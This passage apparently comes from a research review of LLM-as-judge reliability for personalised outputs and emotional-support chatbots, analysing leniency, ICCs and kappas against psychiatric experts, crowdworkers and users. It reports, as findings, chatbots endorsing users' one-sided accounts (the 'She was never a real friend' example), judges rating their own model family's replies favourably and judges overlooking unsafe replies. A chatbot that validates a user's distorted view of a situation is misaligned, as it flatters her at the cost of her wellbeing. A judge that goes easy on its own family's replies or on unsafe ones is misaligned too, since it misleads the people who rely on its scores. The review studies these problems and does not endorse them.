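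Zhang and colleagues also used third-party annotators, though they write that the user should ideally be the rater. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) used ratings from the users themselves, for personalised research reports and the profiles behind them. Four judges received the same background information as the users, including the papers the users had chosen, plus six examples, and predicted which outputs the users had disliked. They did no better than always giving the more common answer, which would be right two times out of three because the test matched every disliked output with two liked ones.

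One of those two liked outputs was always the one most similar in style to the disliked output, which makes the test hard by design. The judge had to infer what the person wanted and notice small differences. Personalized RewardBench made its pairs easier to tell apart by giving the judge a list of what the person wanted and replies written to meet or miss it. The 97.5% and the failure to beat a constant answer are therefore compatible.

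More information about a user doesn't always point to one answer. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) tested how well judges could predict whether Netflix users would engage with what their homepage offered. It found that a judge could give coherent reasons for opposite predictions from the same history. Someone who has just watched five crime series may want a sixth, or may be tired of them. Better prompts helped, but the judge still did much worse than a conventional prediction model with hand-designed inputs. Only a version aligned with users' recorded behaviour caught up. Engagement data come from the users themselves, though engagement isn't the same as satisfaction.

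Before recruiting users, a team can quickly check whether the judge uses a person's profile by giving it someone else's. If its verdicts stay the same, it is rating general quality, as GPT-4 seems to have done in many PRISM cases. Changed verdicts show that the judge is using the profile, but only the users can say whether it is using it correctly.

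## Emotional support: psychiatric experts compared with four commercial judges

Only the user of an emotional support chatbot can say whether a reply comforted her, but she may not notice unsafe advice, so researchers often have clinicians rate the replies. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) had people with psychiatric training and four commercial judges rate the same replies. The judges ranked the chatbots by empathy much as the experts did, but scored them far too high. They agreed with the experts least on relevance and safety.

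### Ten replies to one message

The study's dataset, MentalBench-100k, contains 10,000 messages from people seeking help with their mental health. The messages come from three public collections of counselling conversations, parts of which a language model had already reworded. Each message has one human-written reply and nine replies from language models, which ranged from GPT-4o to small open models such as Qwen 3 4B. The models were instructed to answer as a licensed psychiatrist.

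For a second dataset, MentalAlign-70k, the experts and the judges rated all ten replies to 1,000 of these messages on seven attributes, giving 70,000 ratings from the experts and 70,000 from each judge. Four attributes concern the content of a reply: guidance (clear next steps), informativeness (useful suggestions), relevance and safety. The other three are empathy (warmth and validation), helpfulness (whether the reply would ease distress) and understanding (whether it reflects the person's experience accurately).

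The experts and the judges used the same rubric, which describes all five scores for each attribute. For empathy, a reply scores 5 if it fully acknowledges and validates the person's feelings, 4 if it is warm but could go deeper, and 3 if it shows some emotional understanding. This rubric is more precise than the ES-MemEval rubric, which mostly lists deductions. But each judge still gives all its scores in one response and writes its explanation after them, so the explanation can't influence the scores.

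Three people with psychiatric training rated the replies without knowing who or what had written them. Each message and its ten replies took 5 to 10 minutes to rate, or 80 to 170 hours in total. That total is consistent with each reply being rated once, so probably only one expert scored each message, and the paper does not report how well the experts agreed. Each message required seventy scores, which leaves 4 to 9 seconds per score, including the time to read the replies, so the human ratings may be quite noisy.

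The judges were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To avoid self-preference, Badawi and colleagues left out one model's replies for each judge, leaving those of eight other models and the human-written ones. The published averages show that they left out GPT-4o's own replies when it was the judge but kept GPT-4o mini's, so a preference for its own model family could still have affected its scores.

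Every conversation ends after one reply, so the study can't show whether a judge would detect that a chatbot forgets what the user said earlier, or that its advice gets worse over twenty turns.

### Generous about empathy

This table gives each judge's leniency, in points on the five-point scale.

| Attribute | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 | +0.77 | +0.49 | +0.44 |
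| Informativeness | −0.10 | +0.46 | +0.12 | −0.14 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | +0.39 | +0.40 | +0.43 |
| Safety | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.21 | +0.25 |
| Empathy | +0.64 | +0.82 | +0.70 | +0.58 |
| Helpfulness | +0.43 | +0.67 | +0.75 | +0.47 |
| Understanding | +0.03 | +0.35 | +0.40 | +0.30 |

All four judges rated empathy more leniently than the experts did, by +0.58 for o4-mini up to +0.82 for GPT-4o. On informativeness, three judges were close to the experts, and two of those were slightly stricter. The judges were more lenient on average about guidance (+0.49) than about understanding (+0.27), so they weren't always more lenient about emotional qualities than about content.

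One message in the paper comes from somebody who has constant negative thoughts and feels self-conscious about their weight. The human rater gave seven of the ten replies a 3 for empathy, two a 4 and one a 5. GPT-4o gave the human-written reply a 4 and all nine model-written replies a 5. Several replies open with almost the same words, such as "It sounds like you're carrying a heavy emotional burden". An expert who reads ten of these in a row may find them more formulaic than a judge that sees one at a time does, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the judges saw the replies together.

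The low figures for safety don't mean that the judges were better calibrated there. The experts gave the replies GPT-4o scored an average of 4.71 out of 5 for safety, so GPT-4o could overrate them by at most 0.29 points on average, and it overrated them by 0.22. On empathy, it could overrate them by at most 1.04 points, and it overrated them by 0.82. In both cases, it overrated the replies by about three quarters of the maximum possible amount.

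Human averages can also vary between studies. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) had two raters with psychiatric training score replies from the same nine models to 500 messages. The models' empathy averages ranged from 0.31 points lower to 0.08 points higher than in the larger study, so the judges would look too generous on empathy against either set of raters. The safety averages were 0.03 to 0.22 points higher, a difference about as large as the judges' leniency on safety, so it is unclear whether the judges were too lenient about safety on average or the experts in the larger study were unusually strict.

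### The right order at the wrong level

Badawi and colleagues measured agreement with two forms of the intraclass correlation (ICC). They averaged each system's scores over all messages, then compared the judge's nine averages with the experts' nine. Each cell gives the consistency ICC and then the absolute ICC, which also counts leniency as error.

| Attribute | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
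|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.86 / 0.68 | 0.95 / 0.79 |
| Informativeness | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Relevance | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.34 / 0.14 |
| Safety | 0.69 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.12 |
| Empathy | 0.91 / 0.47 | 0.84 / 0.29 | 0.84 / 0.38 | 0.88 / 0.50 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.46 | 0.73 / 0.39 | 0.87 / 0.66 |
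| Understanding | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.18 | 0.87 / 0.59 |

The gap is widest for GPT-4o on empathy, with a consistency ICC of 0.835 and an absolute ICC of 0.288. The published mean squares show where it comes from. They are 0.318 between systems, 2.997 between the two raters (GPT-4o and the experts) and 0.029 for the residual error. With two raters and nine systems, the formulas give

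$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{0.318 - 0.029}{0.318 + 0.029} \approx 0.83$$

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{0.318 - 0.029}{0.318 + 0.029 + \frac{2}{9}(2.997 - 0.029)} \approx 0.29$$

The only difference is the last term in the second denominator, which comes from GPT-4o's 0.82 points of leniency. A team can ignore that term when comparing the empathy of several chatbots, but not when reporting that its own chatbot reaches 4.8 out of 5, because the experts might have given it a 4.

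GPT-4o's scores also differed less between systems than the experts' scores did. The mean squares and the experts' averages imply that GPT-4o's empathy average rose by about 0.57 points for each one-point rise in the experts' average. For the other three judges, the figure was between 0.59 and 0.69. Badawi and colleagues describe the consistency ICC as a test of ordering, but shrinking the differences between systems also lowers it. A judge that ranked the systems exactly as the experts did but halved the differences between them would get an ICC of 0.80.

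### How much nine averages can show

The human-written replies have a large influence on these results. The paper's table of expert ratings leaves them out, but the averages used for the judges imply that they scored about 2.8 for empathy, compared with 3.62 for the lowest-scoring model, Qwen 3 4B. Without the human-written replies, the variance between the experts' average empathy scores for the systems GPT-4o judged would fall by nearly three quarters. Much of GPT-4o's 0.835 therefore reflects agreement that the human-written replies were the least empathetic, which is little help to someone choosing between two good chatbots.

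This probably also explains why the 95% confidence interval for that figure is so wide, from 0.331 to 0.891. To estimate the interval, Badawi and colleagues repeatedly drew nine systems at random from the original nine, allowing repeats. About 35% of these draws leave out the human-written replies, and the remaining systems are much harder to tell apart.

The study labels the reliability of each combination of judge and attribute as good, moderate or poor based only on the width of this interval, so a combination with a higher ICC can get a worse label. For relevance, Claude's consistency ICC of 0.73 is labelled "poor" while GPT-4o's 0.53 is labelled "moderate", because GPT-4o's interval is slightly narrower. The cut-offs come from the study's own results and split the 28 combinations into 9 good, 10 moderate and 9 poor. Much better or much worse judges would have produced a similar split.

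The study interprets its ICCs using the thresholds in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016), where 0.75 to 0.90 is good. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* advises applying these thresholds only with at least 30 varied targets and three raters, but each ICC here is based on nine targets and two raters.

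None of these ICCs describes agreement on a single reply, because averaging over 1,000 messages removes most of the disagreement. But the paper also publishes each judge's mean squared error on single replies, and from this one can work out the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. With $s_h$ and $s_j$ for the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's scores, and $b$ for the leniency, it is

$$r = \frac{s_h^2 + s_j^2 + b^2 - \text{MSE}}{2 s_h s_j}$$

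For GPT-4o on empathy, the standard deviations are 0.975 and 0.603, the leniency is 0.817 and the mean squared error is 1.391, which gives a correlation of 0.50. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Attribute | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Informativeness | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
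| Relevance | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Safety | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Empathy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Helpfulness | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Understanding | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

A judge with a consistency ICC of 0.84 on system averages can thus agree only moderately with experts on individual replies. Without a figure for agreement between the experts, it is hard to say how much better a judge could do. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) had 27 clinicians rate concerning chatbot behaviour in single turns. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with one another's, so a correlation of 0.5 may be close to what two experts would reach.

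### Why agreement on safety is low

Safety and relevance have the two lowest consistency ICCs for every judge except Gemini. Gemini's ICC for understanding (0.36) is slightly below its ICC for safety (0.38). Badawi and colleagues write that the absolute ICCs for safety and relevance range from 0.12 to 0.28, but their table gives Claude 0.60 for safety and 0.74 for relevance. They suggest that judging these attributes may require expertise that current models lack.

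The narrow range of the scores is another possible explanation. The experts' safety averages for the nine models run only from 4.46 to 4.96, so small errors can change the order. GPT-4o's residual error was in fact smaller for safety (0.016) than for empathy (0.029), but the mean square between systems was about seven times smaller (0.045 against 0.318). If the systems had differed as much in safety as they did in empathy, and the error had stayed the same, the consistency ICC would have been

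$$\frac{0.318 - 0.016}{0.318 + 0.016} \approx 0.90$$

instead of 0.48. This is probably too optimistic, because scores close to 5 leave little room for errors, and a wider range would allow larger ones. But GPT-4o's correlation with the experts on single replies was also about as high for safety (0.52) as for empathy (0.50), so it doesn't seem to have been especially bad at judging safety. The other three judges did do worse on safety than on empathy.

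Judges have done much better on conversations that differ more in risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used 90 simulated conversations with users at various levels of suicide risk. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with clinicians' consensus on safety was 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models also served as judges in MentalAlign-70k, so they don't generally lack the knowledge to rate safety. The newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 and 0.82, which suggests the type of conversation and the rubric matter more than the choice among these judges. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, a judge also distinguished conversations known to be high-risk from those known to be low-risk almost perfectly.

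The narrow range of the experts' scores can't fully explain the low ICCs, however. Their averages for relevance (4.08 to 4.89) and understanding (4.07 to 4.89) cover almost the same range, yet o4-mini's consistency ICC is 0.34 for relevance and 0.87 for understanding. People also seem able to agree on safety despite the narrow range. The consistency ICC for safety between the two studies' human averages for the nine models works out at about 0.88. That figure may be too high, because the studies drew on the same three collections and may share messages and raters.

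A more worrying explanation is that the judges hardly ever took points off for safety. Among the replies GPT-4o scored, the experts' ratings averaged 4.714 with a standard deviation of 0.735. Those two numbers set a minimum for the share of replies that they scored below 5:

$$\frac{(5 - 4.714)^2}{0.735^2 + (5 - 4.714)^2} \approx 0.13$$

GPT-4o's average of 4.932 and standard deviation of 0.463 imply that it scored at most about 3% of the same replies below 5, so it gave a 5 to at least three quarters of the replies that the experts had marked down. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 9% for Claude, 3% for Gemini and 2% for o4-mini. The average leniency of about 0.2 points understates this because most replies were safe and deserved a 5 from everyone.

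Some of the experts' deductions may have had little to do with danger. In the study of 500 messages, at most 1% of replies from seven of the models got a safety score of 3 or less, compared with 8% to 10% for two small Qwen models. One of these, Qwen 2.5, failed to produce a coherent reply in the paper's worked example. Experts also differ about what counts as safe. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, clinicians still disagreed after sessions meant to align their ratings. One disagreement was over when asking about risk introduces new worries. MentalAlign-70k has no ratings from a second expert, so nobody can tell how many of the missed deductions another clinician would have made.

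On this evidence, the narrow range accounts for much of the difference in agreement between safety and empathy, and the judges' tendency not to deduct points lowers agreement further. The results don't show whether the judges missed the problems or detected them but treated them as too minor to affect the score. Either way, a high average safety score from one of these judges is weak evidence that a chatbot's individual replies are safe.

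### Would a fixed correction help?

If a judge is too lenient by a known amount, that amount can be subtracted from its scores. Badawi and colleagues suggest that this kind of calibration could work for guidance and informativeness, and they recommend stricter human oversight for emotional qualities and safety. Three of the four judges need almost no correction on informativeness.

A fixed correction isn't justified for empathy, because GPT-4o's leniency depends on how good the system is. GPT-4o shrank the differences between systems, so its leniency must have been greater for the weaker ones. A straight line fitted to the averages gives a leniency of about 1.3 points for the human-written replies and 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best-rated models. Subtracting 0.82 from both would leave the human-written replies' score too high and Llama's too low. GPT-4o's guidance scores also rise by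 only about 0.63 points for each point in the experts' average, so a fixed correction would be only approximate there too.

The correction helps even less with single replies. GPT-4o's root-mean-square error on empathy is 1.18 points, and subtracting 0.82 from every score reduces it to 0.85. Giving every reply the experts' average score of 3.96 would produce an error of 0.98, so the corrected judge is only slightly more accurate than this fixed score, and the uncorrected judge is less accurate.

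A fixed correction could still give a rough idea of the average level for a similar mix of systems, if the judge, the rubric and the type of message stayed the same. It can't change which of two chatbots scores higher or recover differences missing from the judge's scores. In ES-MemEval, GPT-4o rated its own emotional support at 5.00 both when it had the full history and when it used retrieval. Subtracting 0.82 would leave the two scores tied at 4.18.

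## Empathy: how far experts, lay raters and models agree

In the comparison by Badawi and colleagues, GPT-4o's empathy scores for single replies correlated at only 0.50 with the experts' scores, but the researchers had no figure for how far experts agree with one another. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three experts rate every conversation and used the experts' agreement with one another as the standard for the judge.

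### Twenty-one questions about 200 conversations

In each conversation, one side shares a problem and a person responds. Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, and each dataset has its own set of questions for raters:

- Empathetic Dialogues contains short chats between online workers. Its three questions cover empathy, relevance and fluency, on a scale from 1 to 5.
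- EPITOME contains replies to posts in Reddit's mental health forums. Raters say whether a reply expresses warmth (emotional reactions), asks about the person's experience (explorations) and conveys an understanding of it (interpretations), on a three-point scale.
- Perceived Empathy contains written replies to personal stories. Its nine questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, include how understood, validated or cared for the reply would make the person feel.
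- Lend an Ear contains four-minute chats about a problem at work, in which people comforted an artificial partner. Three of its six questions are about good practice and three about faults, such as dismissing the partner's emotions.

The experts were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar whom one of them had trained. All three co-wrote the paper. Each expert gave 1,050 ratings (21 questions, each answered for 50 conversations), or 3,150 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced 3,150 between them. Crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks, gave another 2,844.

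The experts got only a brief overview and the same questions as the crowdworkers. The model judges' prompt included a long guide to empathic communication and three examples from the dataset with expert scores, which showed how experts used the scale.

### Experts as the standard

Kumar and colleagues argue that the usual practice of treating a human rating as the right answer and counting how often the judge misses it is misleading when competent people disagree. They calculate a weighted kappa, with squared penalties, for each pair of experts and compare it with the judge's kappa against the median of the three expert scores. A judge with a kappa of 0.5 is doing well on a question where two experts reach 0.5, but badly where they reach 0.8.

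The table covers all 21 questions, starting with those on which the experts agreed most. The expert column gives the middle value of the three pairs.

| Question | Dataset | Two experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
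| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Effort put into the reply | Perceived Empathy | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Validated | Perceived Empathy | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Affirmed | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Emotional support | Perceived Empathy | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
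| Accepted | Perceived Empathy | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Cared for | Perceived Empathy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Seen | Perceived Empathy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Empathy | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Emotional reactions | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Relevance | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
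| Validating emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Fluency | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The experts agreed most about things anyone can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and much less about whether a supporter had shown understanding. Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions). The crowd's agreement with the experts hardly followed this pattern (0.17). The median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts.

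How hard a component of empathy is to rate depends on the raters and the rubric as well as the concept. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), a model rated four components of empathy in therapy sessions. It agreed with people most on interpretations and least on emotional reactions, where human agreement was also low. Kumar and colleagues' experts, by contrast, had nearly their lowest agreement on interpretations. A team therefore has to measure its own expert kappa instead of using one from another study.

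Even experts can't separate all of these components. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, an expert's other answers predicted nearly 90% or more of the variation in the score. So a judge that gives almost the same score for "understood" and "validated" may only be scoring the way experts do.

*Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts, but that is generous to GPT-4o. The main results use Gemini. A supplementary table in the preprint compares all three models using prompts with scored examples. The median kappas work out at 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o, which much of the research on companion chatbots uses as a judge.

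All three models agreed poorly with the experts on whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions, with kappas between 0.05 and 0.14 in that table under either of two prompts. In one conversation, the supporter writes "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts marked as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Having few clear cases in the sample could lower kappa, but the experts reached 0.49 with each other on the same conversations. A judge that misses this fault is a poor safeguard for a support chatbot, even if it counts open questions very well.

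### Why a judge can agree better with two experts than they agree with each other

Some faults are harder to notice because they feel supportive. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a reply to an upset person can do. It can Soothe, comforting the person by acknowledging their feelings, calming them down or affirming their worth. It can Reframe, offering another way to see the situation. Or it can Endorse, agreeing with the person's account of what happened and who is to blame, or making the emotion more intense.

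Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care any more. The chatbot could soothe the user ("That must have hurt"), reframe the event ("Could she have been exhausted?") or endorse the user's interpretation ("She was never a real friend"). Endorsing isn't always wrong, since the friend may have behaved badly, but in this example the chatbot presents a guess about her motives as a fact.

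GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts three times each: with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies on nine behaviours, three each for soothing, endorsing and reframing. They first decided whether a behaviour was present and then rated its strength from 1 to 4. Replies in both roles soothed more than replies without a role. The friend replies also endorsed more and reframed less, and the therapist replies did the opposite.

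To check the judges, two raters with clinical training independently scored 60 of the replies. They agreed well on Soothe (a weighted kappa of 0.80) and Reframe (0.69), but only modestly on Endorse (0.40). Each judge's kappa with the experts' average score was between 0.63 and 0.72 on all three constructs, so on Endorse both judges agreed with that average more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

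Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the judges better than the experts. If one expert gives a reply a 2 and the other a 4, they are two points apart, but a judge that gives it a 3 matches their average exactly. Averaging cancels part of each expert's error, so the average is easier to match than either expert's score.

A fairer comparison is with a third expert, who would also benefit from the averaging. If any two experts correlate at $r$ and their errors are independent, another equally good expert should correlate with the average of $k$ experts at

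$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}$$

Weighted kappa with squared penalties is close to a correlation when raters' scores have similar averages and spreads, so the formula gives a reasonable estimate here.

| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| A third expert with their average (estimate) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with their average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
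| Claude Sonnet 5 with their average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Average lay rating with their average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

By this standard, the judges were worse than a third expert on Soothe, slightly worse on Reframe and apparently better on Endorse. But 60 replies are too few to establish the expert standard for Endorse. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64, and if the true value were 0.64, a third expert would reach about 0.71, above both judges. Chi and colleagues also chose the replies to cover low and high Endorse scores from Qwen, which makes agreement easier to reach than in a random sample.

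The same correction applies to Kumar and colleagues' main comparison, because they compared Gemini with the median of three experts but compared the experts with each other in pairs. If the typical kappa between two experts is 0.58, a fourth expert would probably reach about 0.67 with the median, a little above Gemini's 0.60. The experts also had little training in the rating schemes, and Kumar and colleagues point out that trained experts would probably agree more, which would raise the standard further.

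### What lay raters missed

Chi and colleagues also recruited 94 adults in the United States, who each read one post and its three replies. About three people rated each reply. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another on Endorse, with an intraclass correlation of 0.08, compared with almost 0.3 on the other two constructs.

The majority of lay raters detected endorsing behaviour in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) where both experts had marked it as present. With so few cases, the true detection rate for endorsement could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The majority detected 86% of soothing behaviours and 67% of reframing ones. They seldom saw endorsement where both experts had ruled it out, so they were mostly missing it rather than guessing.

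The lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings of how desirable the replies were didn't differ significantly either. A team using such ratings to choose between the friend and the therapist would have had no reason to prefer either, although the friend more often confirmed the writer's view of the conflict.

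The lay raters may still have been right, because Chi and colleagues asked them how helpful the replies were, and a reply can be helpful and still endorse somebody's view. The difference between the two roles was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations on Endorse, and the study didn't follow anyone to find out whether endorsement worsened their distress or conflict. But it does show that similar preference ratings can hide a difference that clinicians might care about.

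### Empathy in conversations that go wrong

Single replies are easier to rate than long conversations in which the user becomes more and more hostile. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created such conversations for *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, using a simulated user who starts mildly confused, then blames others, challenges the chatbot and finally refuses to take any responsibility. GPT-4o scored five chatbots from 1 to 10 on four qualities. Three trained graduate-level researchers, who had not helped write the paper, rated 70 of the dialogues using the same rubric.

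The first column of figures gives the reliability of the three raters' average. The second estimates how well another equally good rater would correlate with that average.

| Quality | Reliability of the human average (ICC) | One more human rater (estimate) | GPT-4o (Spearman correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Respectful tone | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
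| Ethical guidance | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o agreed with the human ratings most closely on empathy, about as well as another trained rater would have. Its agreement was clearly worse on ethical guidance and specificity, though with 70 dialogues each correlation could easily be off by 0.1 to 0.2. Human reliability was almost the same for all four qualities in Deng and colleagues' own figures, which hardly supports their suggestion that ethical judgements are a problem because people agree less about them. It seems more likely that GPT-4o and the raters used different criteria to judge how a chatbot should respond to someone who excuses bad behaviour.

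### Why judges look better in these studies

Badawi and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated empathy far too generously. Kumar and colleagues' results were more favourable, partly because judging whether a supporter asked questions is a much narrower task than rating a reply's empathy from 1 to 5. When they used a single broad question about empathy, in Empathetic Dialogues, Gemini's kappa fell to 0.35 and GPT-4o's was 0.29.

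The statistic makes a large difference too. Deng and colleagues report Spearman correlations, which ignore leniency. Weighted kappa with squared penalties counts it. It can be written as

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_h^2 + s_j^2 + b^2}$$

with the mean squared error (MSE), standard deviations ($s_h$ and $s_j$) and leniency ($b$) as before. For GPT-4o's empathy scores in the comparison with psychiatric experts, this gives

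$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{1.391}{0.975^2 + 0.603^2 + 0.817^2} \approx 0.30$$

So the same ratings yield a correlation of 0.50 and a weighted kappa of 0.30. The kappa is almost identical to GPT-4o's 0.29 on the broad empathy question. The close match is partly luck, since the 0.29 comes from only 50 conversations, but the two studies' results conflict much less than their conclusions do.

Leniency can't explain everything, because the model judges in Kumar and colleagues' study seem to have been somewhat lenient too, and in the main results they still reached high weighted kappas on narrow questions. The models' ratings typically lay between the experts' and the crowd's, and the crowd's average was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions.

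Judges also agree more closely with human ratings when those ratings are more reliable. All three studies in this section compared judges with the average or median of two or three raters, which contains less random error than a single expert's score. All three also used material with large differences in quality. Kumar and colleagues deliberately included high-scoring and low-scoring conversations from three of the datasets. One of Deng and colleagues' chatbots, Cosmo-3B, averaged 4.2 for empathy, while the others averaged between 6.4 and 7.5.

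Kumar and colleagues also studied only support written by people, who often give clumsy advice or talk about themselves. Current chatbots rarely do either so openly. They more usually offer fluent but generic sympathy, and a judge that can detect when a person has failed to ask a question may still give all these generic replies a 5.

### Clinicians, crowdworkers or the person being supported

Experts and crowdworkers rated the conversations as outsiders, but for six of the Perceived Empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues could compare their ratings with those of the people who had shared the problem and received the reply. The median kappa with these people's ratings was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. A judge that closely imitates experts may therefore be a poor guide to how a reply felt to the person who received it.

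However, the recipients mostly used scores from 5 to 7, and the crowd also rated generously. Kumar and colleagues point out that both groups may have wanted to be nice, which would make their ratings similar even if they didn't agree about quality. Kappa can't distinguish these explanations because it counts differences in level, but correlations between the same ratings would help. Adding Gemini's scores would show whether a judge that agrees with experts can predict what recipients feel.

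The available evidence suggests that it is hard to predict how empathetic users will find a chatbot's replies. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers talked to chatbots about their own questions and problems and rated the empathy of the replies turn by turn. A language model predicted these ratings on a five-level scale with 48.7% accuracy and a Spearman correlation of 0.37. Some of what the users wanted wasn't in the text. One wrote only "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and the chatbot answered about adopting a child. A single reply that the user rated poor was associated with an overall empathy rating about 0.66 points lower, so averaging a judge's scores over all the turns may miss what mattered most to the user.

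Research on human therapists gives a reason to take clients' ratings seriously. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples totalling 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between empathy and how well therapy worked. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which clients' ratings of empathy predicted success better than therapists' or observers' ratings did.

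But users can also fail to notice something that affects them. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot with 13 people over six weeks. Participants struggled to tell the versions apart by empathy and often rated the unempathetic one more engaging and useful. Yet the more empathetic versions were associated with larger average increases in their step counts. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result fits Chi and colleagues' finding that people can overlook what a reply is doing.

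Clinicians are the better comparison for faults that can harm a user even when she likes the reply, such as dismissing her feelings, confirming a false belief about a friend or missing a sign of suicide risk. Clinicians can agree well with each other if the rubric is narrow enough. In *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests how safely chatbots respond to users at risk, chance-corrected agreement between practising clinicians was 0.77, and model judges agreed with them at least as closely. When the task is to choose the better of two chatbots overall, comparing the judge with one clinician isn't enough. In *EMPATH* (2026), the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with one psychologist in 76% of comparisons and with another in 60%, and only the first result was distinguishable from chance.

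Crowdworkers are the weakest standard for judging emotional support. They are cheap, but they have neither a clinician's training nor the user's knowledge of how the reply felt. In Kumar and colleagues' data, averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't bring them up to the experts' level. Crowdworkers can still be useful for rating obvious behaviours if a team first checks a sample of their ratings against experts' ratings.

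A team that wants to claim its chatbot comforts people should therefore compare its judge's ratings with those of the chatbot's users. Each user should probably compare two replies to her own message, because *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found that users differ in their absolute empathy ratings but tend to agree on which of two replies is more empathetic. To claim that the chatbot's support is sound, the team needs at least two clinicians to rate the same conversations, so that it can measure how far they agree with each other. It should keep the users' ratings separate from the clinicians', because a single average would hide disagreements between them. The reply that says "She was never a real friend", for example, might please the user and worry a clinician.

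## Judges that favour their own model family

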